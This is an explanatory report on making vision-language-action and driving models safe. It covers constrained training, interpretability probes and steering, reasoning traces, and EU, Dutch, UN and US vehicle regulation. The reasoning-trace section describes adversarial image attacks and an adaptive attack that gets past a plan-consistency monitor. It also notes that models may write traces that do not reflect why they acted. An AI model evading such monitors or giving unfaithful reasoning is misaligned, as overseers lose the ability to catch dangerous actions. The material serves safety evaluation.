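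Other researchers train the model itself to be safe. *SafeVLA* describes a method that first provokes a wide range of unsafe behaviour and then trains the VLA by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The training problem has the general form

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le b$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $R$ is the reward for completing the task, $C$ is the harm done along the way and $b$ is the limit on average harm.

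A model trained this way can plan a route around a hazard from the start, while a barrier filter acts only when the robot gets close. The model needs no extra time to compute corrections. It can also learn to avoid hazards that nobody can express as a distance, as long as the training program can score them. But the limit $b$ applies only to the average harm per run. If $b$ is 0.01 harmful events per run, a model that causes no harm in 99 equally common scenes and one harmful event every time in the hundredth still meets the limit.

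Hu and colleagues object that retraining is expensive and that the robot's safety in unfamiliar scenes still depends on how well the model generalises. Kim and colleagues add that training data rarely includes catastrophic failures, and that if a safety-trained model still makes a mistake, nothing blocks the dangerous command.

Engineers can use both approaches, and Kim and colleagues present their guardrails as a complement to retraining. If retraining makes a VLA less likely to head for a pedestrian, the filter will have to stop it less often. The filter adds the most protection if it fails independently of the VLA, which is more likely if it has its own radar or laser scanner.

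## Does looking inside the model help?

When a vision-language-action (VLA) model steers a vehicle onto an occupied crossing, engineers cannot tell from its commands which fault to repair. With white-box access, they can look for the fault in the model's activations, the vectors each layer computes between the image and the command.

### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. Suppose engineers run the model on 5,000 images of junctions, half of them with a pedestrian on the crossing, and record one layer's activations $h$ for each. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

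$$p(\text{pedestrian}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the images with a pedestrian and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also works on new images, the layer contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of scene.

To train a probe, engineers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns without labels. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain why this is needed. A model represents far more things than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of several, and nobody can read "the gripper is closing" from any one of them. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $u_i$ and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

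$$h \approx \hat h = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \text{minimising}\quad \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i$$

The first part of the training error penalises a poor copy of $h$. The second penalises using many directions at once, so most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it after what is happening when it is active. In an illustration by Ahmed and colleagues, the strengths of six features are (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.5). The active features are "arm approaching the bowl", "gripper closing next" and "arm going down next". The "gripper near the bowl" feature is inactive, so the robot is about to close its gripper too early.

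Neither tool shows that the model uses what it represents. A car's fuel gauge predicts when the engine will stop, but moving the needle will not keep the engine running. To test whether a feature affects the model's command, engineers have to change the feature. They can set the pedestrian feature to zero while a pedestrian is in view, or raise it at an empty crossing, and check whether the command changes. They also need to try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance may alter the command.

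Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a clear case of information that a model holds but hardly uses. They studied five VLAs and a control model without language, in more than 420,000 runs. Probes on the late layers of all five VLAs identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

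### Steering a robot from the inside

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe their work as the first attempt to apply interpretability techniques from language models to large robot models. Part of each transformer layer consists of thousands of units, and each unit adds a fixed vector to the output, multiplied by a strength that depends on the input. Häon and colleagues worked out, without an autoencoder, which words each fixed vector makes more likely. They then selected groups of 10 or 20 units whose words suggested "fast" or "slow" and held those units' strengths constant while the model ran.

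Researchers ran OpenVLA in simulation, ten times on each of ten LIBERO tasks for every setting. The gripper moved 28% further on average with the "fast" units held on than with the "slow" ones, and up to 149% further in some settings. They then tried π0-FAST on a real arm carrying a toy penguin. The "low" units lowered the arm's path and the "slow" units gave the slowest movements, but the "high" and "fast" units made hardly any difference. Each condition had only ten runs. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unaltered movements while the software recorded what the steered model would have done, so the test did not show whether a robot slowed in this way still finishes its task.

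Ahmed and colleagues got stronger effects from single features. They held one feature of OpenVLA at a high value and measured the share of steps on which the arm moved as the feature's name predicts. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, that share rose from 0–25% to 92–100%. Random features of the same magnitude did not steer the arm.

Researchers disagree about how many such features exist. Ahmed and colleagues report an earlier finding by Swann and colleagues that at most one feature in ten was general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The rest were active only in a narrow set of runs or scenes, as if the model had memorised them. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low share of general features to the earlier study's method, which averaged the activations across each frame before fitting the autoencoder. They fitted their own autoencoder to the activations of individual tokens, and kept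 a feature's name only if it still held in runs that had not been used to choose it.

Grant and colleagues recorded the activations from a successful run of one task, then used them to replace the activations in the model's action expert while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They conclude that the activations encode a movement tied to fixed coordinates rather than a concept of the task that could adapt to the new scene.

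That may well be true, since π0.5 also tends to reach for the soup's old location after someone moves it, but the 99.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. The pasted activations went into layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert, which left hardly any of the network to respond to the new scene. Pasting them should therefore reproduce the movement whatever the earlier layers represent. The result also depends on the model and the measure. For GR00T N1.5, the rate was 57.0% when Grant and colleagues compared the commands and 6.7% when they compared the gripper's velocity.

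They repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm. Pasted activations made the arm do the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random changes of the same size did so in 1 of 48. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 runs with pasted activations, but went to the object without them. So the late activations hold a position, which the unmodified model computes from the image.

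### Detecting a state without controlling it

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, measured how large the gap between detection and control can be. They tested two VLMs: LlavaGuard, which its developers built to screen images for safety, and the general-purpose Qwen3.5. The test case was implicit toxicity, where an image and a text are harmless separately but harmful together. Neither model drives, but the left turn has the same structure, because a picture of a pedestrian on a crossing and the instruction "turn left" are harmful only in combination.

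An ordinary probe on LlavaGuard sorted examples into harmless, openly harmful and implicitly harmful with 91.3% accuracy. On groups of examples that it had not been trained on, accuracy fell to 33.4%, which is what guessing would give with three equally common classes. A second probe read only what the image and text contribute jointly,

$$r = h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{text}} + \mu$$

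where $\mu$ is the average activation for harmless examples. It stayed at 98%. On Qwen3.5, the ordinary probe held up at 88%, but its average reading for implicit harm was 0.81 with the image and 0.82 without it. It was evidently reading the text alone.

Park and colleagues then deleted 5% of the highest-ranked features in LlavaGuard, which cut a classifier's reading for implicit harm from 87.3% to zero. This is a weak test, because the classifier reads the same features they edited. When they instead removed selected directions while the model was writing its answers, the share of unsafe answers fell only from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one AI judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. With 200 examples, that is 7 and 15 fewer unsafe answers. For Qwen3.5, they found no setting that reliably suppressed the reading without affecting harmless examples.

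An engineer who finds a signal inside a VLA that reliably indicates a pedestrian can use it to trigger an alarm, as some runtime monitors do with internal features. But strengthening that signal would not necessarily make the vehicle stop.

One fixed change may also be wrong for some inputs. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) note that a safe response may be to refuse a request for help with a crime, but to refer someone with a medical question to an expert. They trained a small network to choose the change for each input, and report fewer hallucinations and safer answers from LLaVA-v1.5 than with a fixed change. A vehicle needs the same flexibility, since it should stop at an occupied crossing but not on a railway line. However, the small network also needs testing because it is itself a learned component.

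### Reasons in the model's own words

NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models seem to offer a simpler way to look inside. They produce a path for the vehicle and write out their reasoning in ordinary language. These reasoning traces are claimed to make the model's decisions transparent. At the junction, a trace might read "Pedestrian on the crossing, so wait before turning left" (an invented example). A reviewer can check that sentence against the camera image without knowing anything about neural networks.

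The trace is still an output of the same network. It explains the path only if the path depends on it, and engineers can test that by intervention too, changing the trace and checking whether the path changes. A match between the two does not prove this dependence, because if a developer rewards a model in training for traces that match its movements, the model may learn to describe a movement it selected for other reasons.

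In July 2026, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam ran tests of this kind for *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*. Instead of Alpamayo, they tested DeepThinkVLA, a robot controller with about 3 billion weights that writes a plan before it moves. When they replaced the object named in the plan with a random one from a list of 29, the success rate fell by about eight percentage points. If the movement depended mainly on the object in the plan, far more runs should have failed.

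They also tested DeepThinkVLA with the plan switched off. With heavy noise in the camera image, it did 1.5 points better with a plan than without one, which could easily be chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the model was not trained to act without a plan. In another test with altered images, the size of the change in the plan had a correlation of 0.44 with the size of the change in the movement, but the altered image could have caused both.

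Trinh and colleagues next examined whether software could use the plan to catch an attack. Their check gives each plan a score,

$$s = 0.5\,S_{\text{object}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{direction}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{gripper}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{grammar}}$$

Despite its name, the plan–action consistency check compares the plan with the instruction, and it relies mostly on whether both name the same object. It separated plans with a swapped object from normal ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.996 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Against an attacker who knew how the check worked and adapted to it, the score fell to 0.493. In live runs, the adapted attack cut the share of corrupted plans the check flagged from 98.9% to 5.5%, slightly below its 6.3% false-alarm rate on normal runs. The adapted attack disrupted the robot's tasks just as much as the original attack.

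Altered images got past the check without any adaptation, with scores between 0.46 and 0.69. The plan and the movement both come from the same distorted image, so they tend to go wrong together. If a VLA misses a pedestrian, its trace will probably leave her out too, so the trace and the path will agree.

The team also combined the check with a detector for unusual movements, and this monitor stopped every run it flagged. Under a strong attack on the image, 49.8% of runs succeeded without the monitor and 42.2% with it. The monitor could not raise this rate, because a stopped run counted as unsuccessful. It flagged 27.7% of the attacked runs, and about 20 of those 27.7 percentage points were runs that would have failed. It therefore stopped roughly 40% of the failures and 15% of the successes, which might be a good tradeoff where a failure could injure someone.

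A model that reasons before acting might cope better with bad images. Trinh and colleagues compared DeepThinkVLA with OpenVLA-OFT and with RD-VLA, which reasons by repeating an internal calculation without producing text.

| Model | Form of reasoning | Clean success (%) | Heavy camera noise (%) | Calculated image attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 96.5 | 89.0 | 18.2 |
| DeepThinkVLA | Written plan | 93.0 | 92.7 | 49.8 |
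| RD-VLA | Internal, unwritten | 89.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

RD-VLA was by far the most fragile. Increasing the repetitions of its internal calculation from 8 to 12 hardly changed how much it amplified a disturbance, so the extra repetitions were not the reason. But because there was only one model for each form of reasoning, the effect of the reasoning can't be separated from the effects of size, training data and design. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the measurable safety benefit of a written plan is that people can inspect it.

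### What would count as safety evidence

For the left turn, a safety argument based on the model's internals would have to cover every mechanism that could move the vehicle onto an occupied crossing. Current tools can leave out information the model needs to do its task. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with copies from an autoencoder fitted to averages over 50 action tokens. The copies captured more than 95% of the variation in those averages, yet success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. A feature can also look harmless when deleted only because other features do the same job. Grant and colleagues found that deleting a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried.

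The evidence would also need known error rates. If engineers name a feature "pedestrian on the crossing", they have to know how often it stays off when somebody is there. To show that this happens less than once in 1,000 times, they would need about 3,000 images of occupied crossings from real use without a single miss, according to the zero-failure bound. White-box access doesn't remove the need for this testing, and Srivastava's theorem about probes does not yet provide an alternative.

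The tools that locate causes have errors of their own. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions in 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO and looked for the layers where the change affected the predicted movement. The reliable method, activation patching, copies one layer's activations from the run with the correct instruction into the run with the altered one and measures how much the error changes. It needs a separate run for every layer. A cheaper method estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the error:

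$$\text{effect} \approx (a_{\text{correct}} - a_{\text{altered}})\cdot \nabla_a\,\text{error}$$

For GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was only 0.089, and when the altered word was a direction such as "left", the estimate often had the wrong sign. An engineer who had checked the shortcut only on GR00T and then used it on π0.5 would have misunderstood how π0.5 works.

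Finally, the findings would have to still hold after retraining, or engineers would have to repeat the work after every update. Somewhat encouragingly, when Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning, the largest changes were almost all in the units' links to action tokens, and the links to ordinary words changed little. But they also found that a unit's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and they say they do not fully understand how fine-tuning affects steering. Engineers could use a saved set of labelled images to check after each update that a feature still responds to pedestrians. If they have to fit a new autoencoder, they must find and name its features again.

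### Finding the fault after a failure

Diagnosis doesn't need such high standards. An engineer with a broken robot needs a good guess about the cause and a way to test it, and a wrong guess wastes time.

When a gripper closes short of a bowl, a video cannot show whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. Ahmed and colleagues treat an active "closing next" feature and an inactive "near the bowl" feature as a sign that the decision was at fault. They tested their method on three VLAs in simulation and on a real robot with π0.5. For π0.5 in simulation, the named features separated failed runs from successful ones as well as the full activations did (0.991 against 0.988), with half as many false alarms. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, sorting features by whether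 they are associated with successful runs or with a type of failure it calls state hallucination.

Such findings can keep a developer from fixing the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues concluded that π0.5 often locates a moved object but still reaches for the old place. If so, training it to recognise the object better would be a waste of effort. Grant and colleagues found a possible place to start a repair, in the activations at the instruction's position in the VLM. Editing these activations made the robot choose the right goal without any instruction in four of the five VLAs, while random edits of the same kind did not.

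A record of named features could also help after an accident, as the logged labels did after the Uber crash in Arizona. If the "pedestrian" feature had switched on and off before an impact, investigators would know to examine it first. They could replay the recorded images with that feature kept on and see whether the vehicle brakes.

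## How do regulators approve vehicles whose behaviour cannot be fully specified?

In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a procedure called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use, as the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, explains. Both systems developed around parts such as brakes and lamps, which engineers can specify and measure.

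*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) examined how European regulators adapted type approval to driverless vehicles. It builds on three kinds of opacity described by the sociologist Jenna Burrell: secrecy, lack of technical training, and the mismatch between how learning algorithms calculate and how people reason. Eriksson adds a fourth kind that an authority would face even with full access to the weights, because some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment.

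### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

Eriksson analyses the rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles. In his account, regulators restrict these vehicles to an operational design domain, test the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its components, and keep assessing the vehicles on public roads after approval.

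The EU also allowed manufacturers to register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. This cap reduces how many people a hidden fault can affect, though it doesn't make a fault less likely. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap only for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 kilometres an hour.

In scenario tests under the valet parking rules, testers put an object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of place, including behind a curve, near the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop, then continue once they remove the object. In other tests, an object moves across the car's path, sometimes from behind an obstruction. Testers would run the same tests on a car with a laser scanner and handwritten rules as on one with a VLM.

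The choice of object is a weak point. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system could not detect a crawling toddler, its manufacturer might therefore propose a standing child. The approval authority can resist this because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios. The car must also avoid all collisions with road users who cross its path, whatever their size, but eight placements are only a small sample of the situations this requirement covers.

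Another clause requires the manufacturer to make safety arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, making or operating the driving system, including contracted suppliers. This would probably cover a company that supplied a VLM, which partly fills the gap that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves for hosted models. However, the clause does not by itself give the authority the model's training data.

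### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands. The software is a driver assistance system, so the regulation on driverless vehicles does not apply. The car steers and accelerates, but the driver remains responsible and must be ready to take over at once. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel.

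UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for systems that assist continuously with steering and speed without taking over the whole driving task, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2025). Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law for features that existing rules do not properly cover. This article lets one country approve a new technology provisionally on its own territory while it seeks wider acceptance, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla seeks EU nod for self-driving tech* (2026). RDW says Ford's hands-off motorway system also has an Article 39 approval.

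Tesla describes its system as trained on billions of kilometres of driving. RDW's public statements do not describe the architecture, and the system may or may not be a multimodal foundation model. The case is relevant either way, because RDW had to judge a learned driving system largely by its behaviour.

RDW and Tesla have published how much testing was done but few of the results. Electrek (2026) lists 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 rides with customers, more than 4,500 track scenarios and documents on over 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary debate in June, lists 1.8 million kilometres of European data, more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself, and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also compared test cars with the system to recent Teslas without it, and its data experts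 reviewed Tesla's statistics.

The authority concluded that the system met the requirements, but it has not published the rates behind the comparison. It says it cannot always release substantive information because manufacturers share commercially sensitive material. TimesLIVE reports that Tesla sought to keep such information confidential, according to emails released after a public records request.

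RDW's published conclusion also became weaker. In its explanation of the April approval, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", citing its strict monitoring of the driver. In June it called the system "at least as safe". RDW did not explain the change, and without the data outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate.

### What the Dutch figures can support

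The test distance was short for comparing crashes. At the American injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.8 million kilometres of ordinary driving would produce about 0.9 injuries, and a car twice as dangerous would produce fewer than two. Any reliable comparison over that distance must have used more frequent events, such as hard braking.

RDW reported that between the approval and June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system drove about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. At the American rates, ordinary driving over that distance would produce about 11 injuries and 0.16 deaths, so the absence of injuries would be encouraging, but the absence of deaths would show very little. RDW does not define a relevant incident or state how much of the distance was driven with the system switched on.

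The record also belongs to the car and the driver together. Let $e$ be the rate at which the system makes errors that would cause a crash, and $c$ the share of them that the driver corrects. The crash rate is

$$r = e\,(1-c)$$

Suppose that, once every 10,000 kilometres, one system makes an error that will cause a crash unless the driver corrects it, and drivers correct 99.9% of these errors. Another system makes one every 1,000 kilometres, but its drivers correct 99.99%. Under supervision, both crash once every 10 million kilometres, but without a driver the second would crash ten times as often as the first. A good record under supervision is therefore not evidence that a car is ready to drive alone, and the record may worsen if drivers become less attentive.

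### Objections and the European vote

Officials in other countries disagreed about the system. Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*, drawing on emails obtained by Reuters, reports that a Swedish official was surprised that the car could exceed the speed limit. A Finnish official asked whether Tesla was really offering hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 kilometres an hour. A Danish official was impressed by how it handled rush-hour traffic in Copenhagen.

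In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaigning organisation, asks RDW how reliably the car detects a driver who is holding something, whether testing took place in other member states, and how RDW monitors safety in use. The Finnish official's question about ice shows why testing in other member states matters. RDW reports tests in extreme weather but does not say how much of the driving was on ice, and a clean record on Dutch roads is weak evidence of safety in a Finnish winter.

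*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3 cars that stopped in live motorway lanes in the United States in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them from behind and both drivers died. Tesla's reports to the regulator confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but Tesla blacked out the crash narrative and the software version, so the reports don't establish that the software caused the cars to stop. RDW also warns that the European and American versions of FSD Supervised are not comparable, which limits both what the crashes show about the Dutch approval and how far Tesla can rely on American mileage in Europe.

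RDW has already changed the terms and now requires monthly reports instead of annual ones. In November it approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a lower limit on speeding. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the system may now exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, down from 50%. In a 50 km/h zone, this lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a car at 75 km/h needs 2.25 times the braking distance of a car at 50 km/h, while a car at 55 km/h needs 1.21 times. RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, which is less likely to suggest that the car drives itself.

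EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The committee responsible had planned only 25 minutes for the subject at its October meeting and did not vote (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. Until then, the Dutch approval has no automatic effect in other member states.

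### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of international rules for automated driving systems. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries with other systems, such as self-certification in the United States, can also use.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. It also needs a safety management system and a safety case, and it must record driving data and keep reporting on safety after release. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict test methods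 and pass or fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Authorities will therefore have to judge the quality of the manufacturer's safety argument, and two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same vehicle.

The drafters' discussion of animals shows how hard it is to define even basic terms. One participant proposed including animals in "other road users". Some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

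The type-approval text, draft UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force, although some reports in July expected it to be within about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

### Exemptions and warnings in the United States

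The American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has no performance standard for automated driving. In July 2026 it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to collect data for one. A standard based on that work is probably years away.

On 30 July NHTSA gave the robotaxi company Zoox the first commercial exemption for such vehicles. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (Mondaq, 2026). It partly exempts Zoox from eight standards, which cover equipment such as wipers, lamps, brakes and rear visibility (Hunton, 2026). None of these standards tests how the software drives. NHTSA instead controls operation through authorisations that it can update and expand as the technology matures. Zoox also still needs permission from individual states.

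Three weeks earlier, NHTSA had written to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a functional insufficiency rather than a rare edge case. It asked developers to bring solutions to meetings but set no measurable requirement.

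A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would let authorities declare an area closed for up to 72 hours and require driverless vehicles to comply within two minutes. Like a safety filter, this would work even if a vehicle's model did not recognise smoke or a flare. It would not help in the first minutes of an emergency, before the authorities have sent the notice.

### Evidence about learning in aviation

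Aviation regulators want to know how a network learned as well as how it performs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning and its 2025 formal proposal, a developer defines the conditions in which the model will operate and shows that the training and test data represent them. The developer also documents the training, measures how well the model handles data it was not trained on, and verifies that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the trained model.

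A small network trained for one purpose could meet such demands, but a pretrained multimodal model would struggle because its users often lack the required records. OpenVLA's developers, for example, lacked them for the components they built on.

Evidence about training can reveal gaps in the data before anyone is hurt. It can also provide some of the prior confidence needed to draw stronger conclusions from a test without failures. But a data set without gaps shows only that the model had the chance to learn. EASA's approach therefore supplements behavioural testing, and nobody has shown how much confidence it justifies for a model with billions of weights.

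### Learning from public roads

Supporters of approval by observed behaviour can point out that some dangers appear only in use. A limited release provides evidence while few vehicles have the system. If the system prevents crashes, a delay also leads to deaths. RDW believes that correct use of driver assistance improves road safety.

Eriksson describes the same arrangement as a real-world experiment on the public. He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after release. Unlike a Tesla driver who switches the system on, a pedestrian on a crossing does not choose to take part. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC objects that a committee meeting in private could extend one national approval to the whole EU. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted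 driving*, it calls for an EU agency to collect data on these systems, investigate serious collisions and publish its findings.

The November speed change partly supports each side. Surveillance and criticism led to a correction without a fatal crash to prompt it. But the system was already known to allow driving at up to half over the speed limit, and RDW could have refused that feature in April without any data from the road.

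The argument for early release depends on how well the tests before approval predict behaviour afterwards and how quickly surveillance leads to repairs, both of which authorities could measure. For a supervised system, they would need the distance driven with the system on, broken down by road type, weather and software version, and a record of every time a driver had to prevent a collision. If the tests predicted one such intervention every 50,000 kilometres, authorities would expect about 480 over 24 million kilometres. A recorded total of 500 would mean the tests had predicted the risk well, while 5,000 would mean the public had been exposed to about ten times the expected risk, making the case for longer testing before release much stronger.

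For driverless vehicles, authorities need to know how many emergency scenes the vehicles encountered as well as how many they disrupted. Twenty blocked ambulances would be a rate of 20% in 100 encounters, but 0.02% in 100,000. Authorities also need to know when each kind of failure was first reported, when it was repaired, and what injuries occurred in between. They could publish all of this without revealing a manufacturer's code or model weights.
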